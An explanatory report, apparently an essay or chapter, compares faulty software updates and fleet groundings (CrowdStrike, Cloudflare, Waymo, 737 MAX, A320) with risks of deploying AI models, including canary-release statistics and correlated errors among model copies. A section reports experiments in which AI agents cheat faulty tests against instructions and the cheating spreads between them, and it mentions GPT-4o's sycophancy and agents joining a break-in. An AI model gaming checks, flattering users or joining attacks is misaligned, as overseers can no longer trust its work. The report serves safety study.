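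### What outsiders could check

The Austin school district could challenge Waymo's assurances because its buses carry cameras that film vehicles passing the stop arm. Evidence of the freeway incidents came partly from people on the road, including a driver who filmed the Waymo trying to pass the police. Chatbot users have no equivalent of a stop-arm camera, so if a provider announces that it has fixed a dangerous kind of answer, few people outside the company have a record of how often that answer appeared before.

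Cameras record individual failures, but calculating a failure rate also requires knowing how often the cars behaved correctly. In 2025 NHTSA judged from Waymo's mileage and discussions with the company that "the likelihood of other prior similar incidents is high", but it had to ask Waymo for the records. Its request covered every US vehicle with Waymo's fifth-generation system.

Even the public counts are hard to compare. Waymo reported 12 citations by December 2025, while Austin recorded 19 violations and Atlanta's schools recorded another six. NHTSA's summary of its 2026 query lists eight citations from Austin. These counts could all be accurate, since they cover different places and periods and many violations never lead to a citation.

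Waymo could settle much of this by publishing, for each software release, how often its cars meet a school bus with its signals on and how often they pass it. It presumably has these figures, because it told the public that its cars had become better than human drivers in this situation. A failure rate would reveal little about how the software works, although companies often have good reasons to keep safety data confidential. Someone outside the company would need to check the figures, since Waymo would be counting its own mistakes.

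Such figures will matter more as the fleet grows. Waymo reportedly plans to expand to 20,000 cars, about four and a half times the number it recalled in November. If each car drove as much as now and the hazard rate stayed the same, a failed fix would become apparent in less than a quarter of the time, but there would be four and a half times as many violations each week until the company corrected it.

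## The CrowdStrike and Cloudflare outages

Waymo's updates sometimes failed to repair a fault, but at CrowdStrike and Cloudflare the updates caused the accidents. CrowdStrike sells software that protects organisations' computers from hackers, and in July 2024 it sent out a file that crashed about 8.5 million computers. Cloudflare runs a network that carries traffic between websites and their visitors and filters out attacks. In November and December 2025 it made many of those sites unreachable by changing its own settings. Both companies released ordinary software in steps, but they sent out the faulty changes through a faster channel kept for responding to attackers.

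### CrowdStrike's faulty file

CrowdStrike's program, the Falcon sensor, runs in the core of Windows and starts early so it can catch malicious software that launches before ordinary programs. A bug in an ordinary program usually closes only that program, but a bug in software running in the core can crash the whole computer.

CrowdStrike releases new versions of its sensor in stages, first to its own staff, then to early adopters and then to everyone. Customers can choose to stay one or two versions behind. Between versions, CrowdStrike sends small files that define the suspicious behaviour the sensor looks for. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) explains that these files exist to keep up with new threats. An automatic checker examined each file, but the company did not release them in stages.

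At 04:09 UTC on Friday 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike sent out a file that made Windows crash. It withdrew the file 78 minutes later, at 05:27. Computers that came online after that were safe, but the correction couldn't fix machines that crashed before they could download it. GeekWire reported that someone had to start each of those machines in Windows' safe mode and delete the file.

Microsoft estimated that the 8.5 million machines were less than 1% of all Windows computers, but many belonged to organisations that run critical services. PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Grill CrowdStrike on IT Outage and Cybersecurity Gaps* lists 3,000 cancelled flights, 11,800 delayed ones, cancelled surgeries and disrupted emergency call centres. CrowdStrike detected the fault and withdrew the file in little more than an hour, but its customers needed up to ten days to get their machines working because a remote update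 could not repair the damage. By 29 July about 99% of sensors were online again.

### Why earlier deployments had not exposed the fault

The file held rules for spotting attacks that abuse the channels Windows programs use to exchange data. Each rule had 21 fields to compare with 21 pieces of information about what the computer was doing, but the sensor's code supplied only 20. According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), this mismatch had existed since the company introduced the rules in a new sensor version that February.

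The missing value did no harm for almost five months because every rule had a wildcard in the 21st field. A wildcard matches anything, so the sensor never had to look the value up. CrowdStrike's 12 automated test cases also used wildcards there, as did the four rules it released in March and April. On 19 July, one of two new rules required a specific value in the 21st field. When the sensor tried to read the missing value, it went past the end of the list into invalid memory, and Windows crashed.

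The automatic checker missed the problem because it, too, assumed that the sensor would receive 21 values. CrowdStrike also relied on the earlier rules having worked. Those rules had run on a huge number of computers, but none of that use could have triggered this failure. Loading the new file on a single test computer would have been far more informative.

CrowdStrike corrected the count and made the sensor check the length of the list before reading from it. It now tests every new rule before release and sends it to a small group of machines, then to increasingly large groups, pausing at each stage to check for crashes. Adam Meyers, a senior vice president, told Congress in September 2024 that customers can choose to receive the files early or late (The Record, *CrowdStrike tells Congress of two process changes to address July outage incident*, 2024). The company was still releasing 10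 to 12 of these updates a day, according to IT Brew's *CrowdStrike exec apologizes to Congress for July outage* (2024).

### Cloudflare's outages in late 2025

One of Cloudflare's services uses a machine-learning model to estimate whether each visitor to a website is a person or a bot. The model needs a file listing the features it should consider. Cloudflare regenerates this file every five minutes and sends it to its whole network, because bot operators keep changing their methods.

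On 18 November 2025, a change to database permissions filled the file with duplicate entries. The file normally lists about 60 features, and the software could handle at most 200. When the file exceeded that limit, the software failed instead of ignoring the file, and from 11:28 UTC visitors to many websites saw an error page. Most traffic was flowing again by 14:30, and everything worked by 17:06. Matthew Prince, Cloudflare's chief executive, called it the company's worst outage since 2019 (Prince (2025), in *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025*).

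An automated test detected trouble within three minutes, but engineers took about two hours to identify the file as the cause. Cloudflare was changing the database gradually, so at first the file was sometimes good and sometimes bad, depending on which part of the database had produced it. The network kept recovering and failing again, which looked like an attack. By coincidence, Cloudflare's status page, which another company hosts, went down too. Making a change in steps helps diagnosis only if its effects stay within a known group, and here each bad file went to everyone.

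The December outage began with Cloudflare's response to a security emergency. On 3 December, researchers disclosed a severe flaw in React, a popular set of tools for building websites. Attackers were trying to exploit it within hours, according to Cloudflare's *React2Shell and related RSC vulnerabilities threat brief*. To protect its customers, Cloudflare began rolling out, in steps, an increase in the amount of each request its firewall could inspect, from 128 kilobytes to 1 megabyte.

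An internal testing tool couldn't handle the larger size. Engineers didn't need the tool, and it had no effect on customers' traffic, so on 5 December they switched it off through a system that reaches every server within seconds. Nobody had used that switch on this type of rule before, and it triggered a bug that had gone unnoticed for years. Cloudflare (2025) reported the same day that sites accounting for 28% of the web traffic it handles had returned errors for about 25 minutes. Gergely, in *The Pulse*, a newsletter for software engineers, called the change "seemingly innocent". The engineers had been careful with the size increase, which looked risky, but sent this harmless-looking change everywhere at once.

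Cloudflare had received a warning six years earlier, on 2 July 2019, when a badly written firewall rule used up the processing power of its servers worldwide and took its customers' sites down for 27 minutes. *Details of the Cloudflare outage on July 2, 2019* (Graham-Cumming, 2019) explains that ordinary software went first to a site used only by employees, then to some non-paying customers, then to three "canary" sites, and only then to everyone. Firewall rules skipped these stages so that Cloudflare could respond quickly to threats. They went out through a faster channel that typically delivered a change to all of Cloudflare's machines in under 2.3 seconds.

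Graham-Cumming promised staged releases for firewall rules, except in emergencies, and believed that "such an outage will never recur". But Cloudflare continued to send other settings through the fast channel. By November 2025 it could also have learned from CrowdStrike, which had published much the same lesson 15 months earlier. The airline whose crew narrowly missed the mountain near Dulles in 1974 had no way to warn others, whereas Cloudflare had its own warning and a public one, and still had not applied the lesson to all its settings.

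### The "Fail Small" programme

On 19 December 2025, Cloudflare (2025) announced a programme called "Code Orange: Fail Small", which took priority over its other work. On 1 May 2026 it reported that it had finished the changes that would have prevented both outages.

Cloudflare now releases most of its own configuration changes in steps, as it already did with its software. Each team decides beforehand which measurements would indicate a failure. If those measurements worsen during a release, the system rolls back the change without waiting for an engineer to work out what is wrong. In November, such a rollback could have saved most of the two hours that staff spent looking for the cause.

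The software also now keeps using the last good version of a file if it can't read the new one. If there is no good version, it either lets traffic through without the missing check, which engineers call failing open, or blocks the traffic, which they call failing closed. The bot detector fails open because letting in a few bots is better than making a website unreachable. A system that checks passwords should fail closed.

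Cloudflare is also dividing some services into separate copies for different groups of customers, and it updates the copies for free customers first. It started more than 50 releases in a week on one such service, so staged releases can still be frequent. Cloudflare (2026) has written rules based on the lessons, and AI reviewers flag new code that may break them. One rule forbids the programming shortcut that made the software fail in November.

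The programme itself caused an outage on 20 February 2026. That day, Cloudflare began using software to automate a risky manual job, removing blocks of internet addresses that customers no longer wanted it to handle. The software was supposed to request only the blocks awaiting deletion, but an error in the request returned every block, and it began deleting them all. *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026* (Tuber and Trumic, 2026) reports that the software withdrew 1,100 of 4,306 blocks, each of which could contain many addresses, before an engineer stopped it after 50 minutes. The engineer could save the remaining blocks because the software deleted them gradually, at a pace that would have taken over three hours to clear the whole list.

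In *Quick takes on Feb 20 Cloudflare outage* (2026), Lorin Hochstein, a software engineer who writes about outages, pointed out that a known risk remains until the fix is ready. Cloudflare was already building a system for quickly restoring earlier settings, but it wasn't in use yet. At the time of the December outage, the improvements Cloudflare had planned after the November one were also unfinished.

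The companies' own timelines show where the time went in each outage:

| Outage | Reach | First alert | Faulty change stopped | Service restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloudflare, July 2019 | About 80% of traffic | 3 minutes | 25 minutes | 27 minutes |
| CrowdStrike, July 2024 | 8.5 million computers | – | 78 minutes | About 99% within 10 days |
| Cloudflare, November 2025 | Most traffic | 3 minutes | 2 hours 56 minutes | Mostly in 3 hours, fully in 5 hours 38 minutes |
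| Cloudflare, December 2025 | 28% of web traffic | 3 minutes | 24 minutes | 25 minutes |
| Cloudflare, February 2026 | A quarter of customers' own address blocks | 17 minutes | 50 minutes | 5 hours 7 minutes |

(Cloudflare's summaries give different totals for two of these outages, about 2 hours 10 minutes for November and 6 hours 7 minutes for February.)

Rollback worked almost immediately in December because the faulty change had done no lasting damage. In February, engineers stopped the program but then spent hours rebuilding some customers' settings that it had deleted. Similarly, if an AI agent has sent payments or deleted files, its provider can restore the previous model in minutes, but that doesn't bring back the money or the files.

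### How many uses a canary release needs

A canary release tries a new version on a small share of users first. It is named after the canaries miners once carried to warn them of poisonous gas. Engineers can use simple statistics to calculate how rare a fault it can catch.

Suppose a fault occurs with probability *p* in each use, independently of other uses. The chance of seeing no failure in *n* uses is

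*(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−np)*

For a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, this must equal 5%, which makes *np* about 3, so the canary needs about 3/*p* uses. Catching a fault that occurs once in 1,000 uses takes about 3,000 uses.

For a chatbot with a billion uses a day, a one-day canary gives these results:

| Share of uses in the canary | Uses in one day | Rarest fault with a 95% chance of appearing | Failures per day if that fault reached everyone |
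|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 100,000 | 1 in 33,000 | 30,000 |
| 0.1% | 1 million | 1 in 330,000 | 3,000 |
| 1% | 10 million | 1 in 3.3 million | 300 |
| 10% | 100 million | 1 in 33 million | 30 |

A 1% canary release can catch a one-in-3.3-million fault within a day, if the fault shows immediately and someone recognises it. An aircraft type that makes 2,000 flights a day would take more than 13 years to make 10 million flights.

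But the canary can miss rare faults. If nobody sees a failure among the 10 million uses, a fault could still cause up to about 300 failures a day once everyone has the new version. That may be acceptable for a badly formatted table, but not for instructions that could kill someone. A fault that occurs once in 100 million uses has less than a one-in-ten chance of appearing in the canary, and would cause ten failures a day after the full release.

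The faults behind the two companies' network-wide outages were much less rare. CrowdStrike's file crashed Windows machines so readily that a canary release to a handful of them would probably have exposed the fault. If the company had sent the file to 1% of the 8.5 million machines and then stopped, about 85,000 would have crashed. That would still have been a serious accident, so it makes sense to start with a much smaller group.

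The calculation also assumes that the failure never happened before the update, but a harmful update usually makes an existing problem worse. Suppose a chatbot already gives wrong answers to 1% of questions and a new version raises this to 1.1%. The update adds one wrong answer per 1,000, but 3,000 answers would no longer be enough to detect it, because the extra errors look just like the old ones. The company would need about 110,000 answers to have a 95% chance of noticing the increase, with a 5% chance of a false alarm. A popular chatbot produces that many in seconds, but marking them right or wrong is harder.

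False alarms would also interrupt a release about every two days if each of CrowdStrike's 10 to 12 daily updates had a 5% chance of triggering one. Engineers who see that many would soon be tempted to ignore them, so the company would need either a stricter threshold for raising an alarm, which would miss more faults, or a larger canary.

The 3/*p* rule also explains why experience can't yet show whether Fail Small has worked. The Cloudflare outages that stopped most of its traffic, in 2019 and November 2025, were more than six years apart. To be 95% confident from experience alone that such outages had become rarer than one in six years, the company would need about 18 years without one. Until then, the best evidence is that the new safeguards would have stopped the known faults. This is encouraging, but it is biased in favour of Fail Small, just as tests built from an old AI model's failures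 are biased in favour of its replacement.

### Faults that a canary release misses

Some harms, such as growing dependence on a chatbot, take longer to appear than a canary release lasts. A one-day trial won't reveal them even if it includes half of all users.

Other faults have no effect until something else changes. CrowdStrike released its new sensor in steps in February 2024, and that release went well because no rule yet used the 21st field. The bug behind Cloudflare's December outage was in the code for years before anyone used the switch that triggered it. Releasing the program in stages wasn't enough in either case, because each new file or setting also needed its own canary release, however minor it seemed.

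A canary group can also differ too much from the rest of the users. The December fault affected only websites that used an older version of Cloudflare's traffic software together with a particular set of firewall rules. A canary group of sites on the newer version would not have revealed it, however much traffic they carried. Companies often start with their own employees and free customers, because a failure there does less damage. An AI company's employees are unlikely to ask what dose of a medicine to give a sick baby, and they may be quicker than most people to spot a wrong answer. If hospitals and airlines all choose to receive CrowdStrike's files late, the early group will contain few of the systems whose failure would matter most.

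Some problems appear only when everyone has the new version. After Cloudflare restored the bot detector's file in November, the backlog of customers trying to log in overwhelmed its control panel for most of an hour. A small release would not have produced that backlog. Similarly, Waymo's remote staff would not have been swamped during the San Francisco blackout if the company had been running only a handful of driverless cars.

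Finally, a canary release can't catch a fault that nobody dislikes or measures. OpenAI's small A/B test in April 2025 missed GPT-4o's sycophancy because the people in it liked being flattered. Automatic rollback has the same weakness, since it acts only when a chosen measurement gets worse. Crashes and error pages are easy to measure, but a confident wrong answer that pleases users can improve the measurements, and the system would then keep releasing the faulty update to everyone.

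### Urgent and cautious updates

The two companies had a sound reason for their fast update channels. Attackers begin to use a newly disclosed flaw within hours, and they can pick their targets while a careful company is still halfway through its release. If a protective update takes two days to reach everyone, the last customers to receive it are exposed for those two days.

However, few of the changes that caused the outages were urgent. CrowdStrike's file was meant to gather information about attack techniques that might be new. Cloudflare's 2019 firewall rule was a minor, non-emergency change running in a trial mode that could not block anyone. The November 2025 outage was triggered by routine work on a database, and the December outage by switching off a tool that nobody needed. The companies had built the fast channels for emergencies and then used them every day because they were convenient.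 Cloudflare concluded in December 2025 that near-instant deployment is often useful but rarely necessary.

Whether to wait for a canary depends on a comparison:

*wait if harm from delay < chance of a serious fault × damage if it reaches everyone × chance that the canary catches it*

CrowdStrike's figure of eleven updates a day comes to about 4,000 a year. As a rough estimate, suppose one of those 4,000 would crash 8.5 million computers, and that releasing it to a few computers for an hour first would almost certainly catch the fault. Without that step, updates would crash an average of about 2,100 computers each. Waiting an hour is worthwhile unless hackers would use that hour to break into more than 2,100 computers that the update would have protected. If a break-in does ten times as much harm as a crash, the threshold falls to about 210. Delaying most updates would probably allow far fewer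 break-ins than either figure, but delaying one that blocks a fast-spreading attack could allow more than 2,100.

Even an urgent update can usually wait a few minutes. In each of Cloudflare's three network-wide outages, an automated alert fired about three minutes after the trouble started. A ten-minute canary test on 1% of its servers would probably have caught all three faults, if Cloudflare had monitored those servers separately. A canary test for slow or subtle faults could run for days alongside the full release, with a rollback ready if it found anything.

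AI providers can also change a chatbot's system prompt, its standing instructions, for all users at once, as OpenAI did to reduce GPT-4o's flattery. Acting quickly was reasonable in that case because the harm was already under way and the change was easy to reverse. A provider has little excuse for sending everyone a new prompt at once to make a chatbot friendlier, since that is not urgent and could change how the chatbot answers a suicidal person.

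## Airliner groundings and failures shared by identical AI copies

CrowdStrike's file caused a common-mode failure, crashing 8.5 million computers because they all ran the same program and received the same file. Airlines face the same danger, since thousands of their aircraft fly with identical software, but regulators can ground a fleet until someone fixes the fault. Nobody has yet taken an AI model that a billion people use out of service in this way.

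### Why a shared trigger gives no warning

Suppose a million machines fail independently, each about once in a million days. About one fails every day, so the maker always has a recent failure to study. Now suppose the machines are identical copies, and a single event that occurs once in a million days makes all of them fail at once. Each machine's hazard rate is the same as before, and the average is still one failure a day. But there is a 99.6% chance that no machine fails in any given decade.

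Identical copies can also share a fault without all failing at once. If a chatbot gives a dangerous answer to one unusual question, every copy has the fault, but people ask the question at different times, so the first few cases can reveal it while most users are still unharmed. The danger is greatest when something triggers the fault in all the copies at once, as a new file or a power cut can.

Faults like those in the Boeing 737 MAX and the Airbus A320 give some warning. Every affected aircraft had the same weakness, but a bad sensor or a stray particle had to trigger it in each one.

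### The Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX had a flight-control function called MCAS, which pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the aircraft was pointing too steeply into the oncoming air. On 29 October 2018, Lion Air Flight 610 crashed shortly after taking off from Jakarta. A repair shop had miscalibrated one of the aircraft's two sensors for this angle, and MCAS responded to the false readings. According to the FAA (2020), each time the pilots corrected the aircraft with the electric trim switch and let go, MCAS waited five seconds and pushed the nose down again. The pushes added up until the pilots could no longer counter them with the control column alone. The aircraft could display a warning that the two sensors disagreed, but only if the airline had chosen an optional display.

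On 7 November the FAA ordered crews to use a revised emergency procedure. It also told Boeing to address the software, but the aircraft stayed in service. In December the FAA estimated the risk at about 15 accidents over the fleet's lifetime, according to American Machinist's *US Investigator Raps Boeing and FAA for 737 MAX Certification*. On 10 March 2019, 132 days after the first crash, Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed shortly after leaving Addis Ababa. The two crashes killed 346 people.

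NBC San Diego reported that the FAA was the last major regulator to ground the MAX. Some of its engineers in Seattle had recommended grounding it immediately. According to The Independent, one drafted an estimate that an official summarised as a 25% chance of another accident within 60 days. Managers never reviewed the draft because it lacked detailed flight data. Senior officials waited until satellite tracking and wreckage linked the two crashes, then grounded the aircraft on 13 March.

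If the draft estimate was right, the fleet would have had a crash about every 209 days on average, and the chance of a third crash during the FAA's three-day wait would have been 1.4%. The earlier decision to keep the aircraft in service after the first crash was much more dangerous. Over the following 132 days, the chance of a second crash was about 47%, or somewhat less because the fleet was smaller then.

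Within about a week of the Lion Air crash, the FAA had identified an unsafe condition that existed on every MAX. The FAA could reasonably have hesitated to ground a fleet over one badly repaired sensor, and one crash is poor evidence of how often an aircraft type will crash, but a defect shared by every aircraft was a better reason to act than any accident rate. The FAA's first remedy relied on pilots to recognise the problem and respond in time. It later required a design in which safe flight did not depend on how quickly the crew carried out an emergency procedure.

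The grounding lasted 20 months, the longest for a jetliner in US history (Levin, 2020, *FAA gives Boeing 737 Max the green light to fly again*). AirlineRatings reported that by the end it covered 837 aircraft, including 387 that airlines already had. Boeing rewrote the software so that MCAS compared both sensors, acted only once per event and left the pilots enough control to recover. The FAA's *737 MAX Timeline* (2020) records that the agency lifted its order on 18 November 2020, on condition that airlines install the new software, test the sensors on each aircraft and retrain their pilots. FAA staff also inspected each aircraft built during the grounding before certifying it.

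Engineers kept learning while the fleet was on the ground. More than 40 FAA staff worked full-time on the review, which took over 60,000 hours. Together with Boeing, they identified a very rare flight-computer failure that could also have moved the stabiliser, the surface that MCAS used to push the nose down. Boeing added a monitor to detect and shut down that failure. If the MAX had kept flying unrepaired, at a rate of one crash every 209 days, it would have crashed about three more times in those 20 months.

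### The Airbus A320

On 30 October 2025, JetBlue Flight 1230 was cruising in smooth air from Cancún towards Newark when its nose dropped without any command from the pilots. The autopilot corrected this after four or five seconds, according to *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue*, a notice from the French accident investigation agency BEA. The aircraft lost only about 100 feet, but NTSB Reports (2025), an independent site that republishes US investigation records, lists minor injuries to 18 passengers and four flight attendants.

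On 28 November Airbus (2025) announced that intense solar radiation could corrupt data essential to the flight controls. The suspected cause of the vulnerability was L104, a software version in a computer that helps control the aircraft's pitch and roll. FlightGlobal's *A320 grounding linked to software update* describes L104 as an update designed to protect against loss of control.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) issued an emergency order the same day. Its main rule was that airlines had to replace or modify each affected computer before the aircraft's next flight. *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026) has since replaced the order but keeps that rule. An airline could make up to three flights without passengers to reach a place where it could do the work. EASA feared that, in the worst case, the fault could move the controls sharply enough to break the aircraft.

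Most airlines needed only to return to the previous version, L103+, which took two or three hours per aircraft. By 1 December fewer than 100 of the roughly 6,000 affected aircraft still needed the fix, according to The Nation Thailand's *Airbus Confirms A320 Fleet Fix Near Completion After Global Safety Scare* (2025). The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026) estimated a labour cost of $255 per aircraft for about 550 aircraft in the United States, but had no figure for parts.

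| | Boeing 737 MAX | Airbus A320 family |
|---|---|---|
| Event that exposed the fault | Crash on 29 October 2018 | 22 minor injuries on 30 October 2025 |
| Time until regulators stopped flights | 135 days | 29 days |
| Aircraft affected | 387 in airline fleets | About 6,000 |
| Main remedy | New software and pilot training | Previous software version |
| Time to return | 20 months in the United States | Under 3 days for most |

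The A320 order affected 15 times as many aircraft as the MAX grounding, after an incident in which nobody died. Regulators could act on weaker evidence because complying with an unnecessary order would take most airlines only a few hours per aircraft. The 29 days of analysis were still the longest part of the process. If each affected aircraft made five flights a day, the fleet made about 870,000 flights with the suspect software in that time.

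Investigators have not settled the cause. SIDC, Belgium's solar research centre, notes that no solar particle storm occurred in late October 2025, so a cosmic ray from outside the solar system is a likelier trigger. In *Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?*, the safety engineer Daniels (2026) suspects that particles often corrupt data in aircraft computers at cruising altitude, but is surprised that the new software led to an upset so soon after release. Airliners normally guard against such errors by having several computers do the same calculation and compare results. Daniels suspects that L104 added a function that the other computers did not check, though he says this is a guess.

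A majority vote among three computers protects well against independent errors. If each computer is wrong once in 1,000 calculations, independently of the others, at least two will be wrong on the same calculation only about three times in a million. But if all three run the same faulty program on the same data, they can all give the same wrong answer, which the vote will not catch. The same problem arises when several copies of an AI model check one another's work.

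### What made the groundings possible

Regulators knew whom to contact, and the FAA sent its A320 order directly to every known US owner and operator. Each airline could then look up which computers its aircraft carried. These records weren't perfect. According to the trade publication ch-aviation, American Airlines first thought that about 340 of its aircraft had the fault, then reduced the number to 209 after Airbus clarified which ones it meant. But the records allowed airlines to keep unaffected aircraft flying. Turkish Airlines, for example, had to check only eight of its 177.

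The regulators also had legal authority to ground aircraft. Under EU law, nobody may fly an aircraft in breach of such an order, and US law lets the FAA skip public consultation when delay would be dangerous. Each regulator's authority is limited to its own jurisdiction, so the FAA could clear the MAX only for US airlines and US-registered aircraft, and other countries made their own decisions.

Finally, a parked aircraft is safe, and airlines can rebook most passengers or use other aircraft. The A320 order still led Avianca to stop selling tickets for more than a week. Even with these advantages, the FAA had no documented process for deciding when to ground a fleet. After reviewing the MAX case, the US transport department's inspector general told the agency to write one, HSToday reported.

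### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and turned off traffic lights across the city. Waymo's driverless taxis are designed to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, and they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But the cars sometimes requested confirmation from a remote worker first. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* explains that so many requests came at once that a backlog formed. Some cars waited in the road and added to the traffic jams.

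Asking for help was a sensible precaution for each car on its own, but it can fail when a whole fleet needs help at once. Suppose, as an invented example, that 800 cars each ask one question an hour, at random times, and the staff can answer 1,200 questions an hour. Random variation would rarely push the total above 900, so the company appears to have plenty of staff. Then a blackout makes every car ask three questions an hour. After an hour, 1,200 of the 2,400 questions are still unanswered, and a car with a new question has to wait an hour for the answer.

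Waymo had adopted these checks when it had fewer cars, and they had worked in smaller power cuts. Staff could keep up until the number of questions passed their limit, so that experience gave little warning. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Bryant Walker Smith adds that some of the stranded cars blocked others, so staff might have had to free them in a particular order. He thinks a system that treats each car as independent may handle this badly. He also warns that if a blackout had cut off all wireless communication, the cars could have received no help.

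Waymo paused its service, directed the cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to its depots in waves. It then began updating the whole fleet so that the cars would take regional power cuts into account and need less help to proceed. Because the cars shared a design, they had all requested help at once, but Waymo could also correct them all together.

### How many opinions ten copies are worth

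Companies often use several AI agents to check a result or vote on an answer. The benefit depends on how often the agents make the same mistakes. Suppose there are *N* agents, each with an error of variance σ², and the correlation between any two agents' errors is ρ. The variance of their average error is the sum of *N* separate variances and *N*(*N* − 1) shared terms of size ρσ², divided by *N*²:

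*variance of the average = σ² × (1 + (N − 1)ρ) ÷ N*

If the agents were independent, ρ would be zero and the variance would be σ²/*N*. The number of independent agents that would do as well as the correlated group is therefore

*effective number = N ÷ (1 + (N − 1)ρ)*

| Correlation ρ | 3 agents | 10 agents | 1,000 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 10 | 1,000 |
| 0.2 | 2.1 | 3.6 | 5.0 |
| 0.4 | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.5 |
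| 0.7 | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.4 |

As the group grows, the effective number of independent agents approaches 1/ρ, where ρ is the correlation between agents. With a correlation of 0.7, a group of any size is equivalent to at most 1.43 independent agents.

In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026) had copies of a small Llama model bet against one another on which of two answers to a question was true. They measured a correlation of 0.70 between the copies, so ten copies were worth about 1.4 independent forecasters. The market chose correctly 67.6% of the time, compared with 70.2% for one copy working alone. Accuracy did not improve as the group grew from five to 40 agents.

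Mixing models from different families reduced the correlation to 0.40, which makes ten agents worth about 2.2 independent ones. Much of the similarity seems to come from training models to give answers people prefer. In one model with 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), this training raised the correlation from 0.47 to 0.75. It also raised accuracy from 68% to 78%, so a more uniform group can still make fewer mistakes. The market experiments used only small models. The questions came from a test of common misconceptions, which probably lead many models to the same wrong answer.

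### Shared mistakes in models from different companies

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* compares the mistakes of more than 350 models from various companies. On one set of multiple-choice questions, pairs of models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If they had picked at random among the wrong answers, they would have agreed 33% of the time. On another set, where most questions had more options, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random picks.

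Comparing the models' shared mistakes with random choice overstates how alike the models are, though, because exam writers try to include tempting wrong answers, and even students who don't know one another tend to pick the same ones. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, corrected for this by measuring how strongly other models tended toward the same mistake on each question. They then chose groups of five models that seemed to produce their answers in different ways. When these groups voted, they gave about a tenth fewer wrong answers than other groups of similar ability. The gain is worthwhile but far smaller than five independent models would provide.

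The errors in forecasts by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models have a correlation of 0.74 to 0.82. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* contrasts this with correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. At the average of 0.77, the three models would be worth only 1.2 independent forecasters. But the paper measures error as the difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counted as zero or one. Two forecasters who both give a coin toss a 50% chance of heads will always have identical errors, even if they share no bias. Some of the correlation therefore reflects how hard the questions were to predict.

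The same research found no sign that human forecasters had begun to copy the models' errors after ChatGPT's launch. The test was too small to rule out a modest effect, and its subjects were skilled forecasters who were more accurate than the models. People who know less about a subject may defer to a chatbot more readily.

Shared judgements can do harm even without a dramatic failure. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* includes a simulation of 20 employers who each interview their top quarter of applicants. If the employers ranked people independently and at random, 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When each employer used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. Some of those people may have been poorly qualified, in which case the models were right to agree. Other research the paper cites suggests that uniform hiring systems can benefit applicants on average,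 because those who receive offers have more to choose from.

Training another model may not provide an independent check either. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) distinguishes mistakes caused by chance during training from those caused by gaps in the data. Training again can help with the first kind. But if, for example, the data include nobody from a rare group of patients, every model trained on them may fail that group. By the 3/*p* rule used for canary releases, the data must cover about 300,000 people to have a 95% chance of including anyone with a condition that affects one person in 100,000.

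### Cheating that spreads between agents

Agents that work together can also copy one another's behaviour, so misbehaviour can spread to agents that would have behaved well alone. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems with a faulty automatic test that correct code failed. Agents could either report the fault or pass the test by cheating, which their instructions forbade. The 17 experiments used about 20,000 agents running six leading models.

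One OpenAI model cheated 7% of the time when working alone. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but the rejected cheats stayed in the shared record, where other agents could see code that passed the test. Of the agents that saw the cheats there, 34% also cheated.

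Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, where each agent could see the work of six neighbours, and planted one persistent cheater in each network. On the first problem, the share of agents cheating rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Testing agents one at a time would have missed most of this behaviour.

The results also suggest several ways to contain the cheating. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. When honest agents in the networks posted warnings, cheating after three rounds was 12% instead of 30%. In a smaller experiment, one cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat, but only 12 did so after one warning and two after a second. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat often cheated again later in the same conversation, but a new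 agent that received only their notes was not much more likely to cheat than usual. When the networks moved on to a second problem, none of their 3,055 agents cheated.

Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task had the same kind of faulty test, so the percentages may not apply to ordinary work. But agents have also misbehaved together outside such experiments. Tieman and Markou note that hundreds of agents took part in the Hugging Face break-in and that few refused. Behaviour that spreads between agents gives a company more warning than a shared trigger does, because it takes several rounds to reach every agent. The company can use that time only if it watches the whole group and can cut the links between agents.

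### The case for identical copies

Diversity among models can also make faults slower to find and fix. Suppose a chatbot handles a billion messages a day and has a fault that appears once in 100 million messages. Its provider sees ten failures a day. If four different models shared the traffic equally, and each had its own fault at the same rate, there would still be ten failures a day in total. But each provider would see only two or three, so finding a pattern would take longer. Engineers would also have four faults to diagnose instead of one, and each fix would apply to only a quarter of the traffic.

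If each failure does the same harm, identical copies are better because their makers learn faster. Diversity is worth the slower learning when many failures at once do more harm than the same number spread over time. A hospital can cope with one computer failure a day for a year, but perhaps not with 365 in one morning. The same is true of power grids, payments and emergency calls. For everyday chatbot answers, one well-monitored model may be safer than four that nobody understands as well.

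A company can also keep most of the benefit of identical copies while preparing for a shared failure. It could run one model for nearly everything and keep a different one ready as a backup. The backup needs at least a little regular use, or its faults will appear only when everyone switches to it.

### Grounding a widely used AI model

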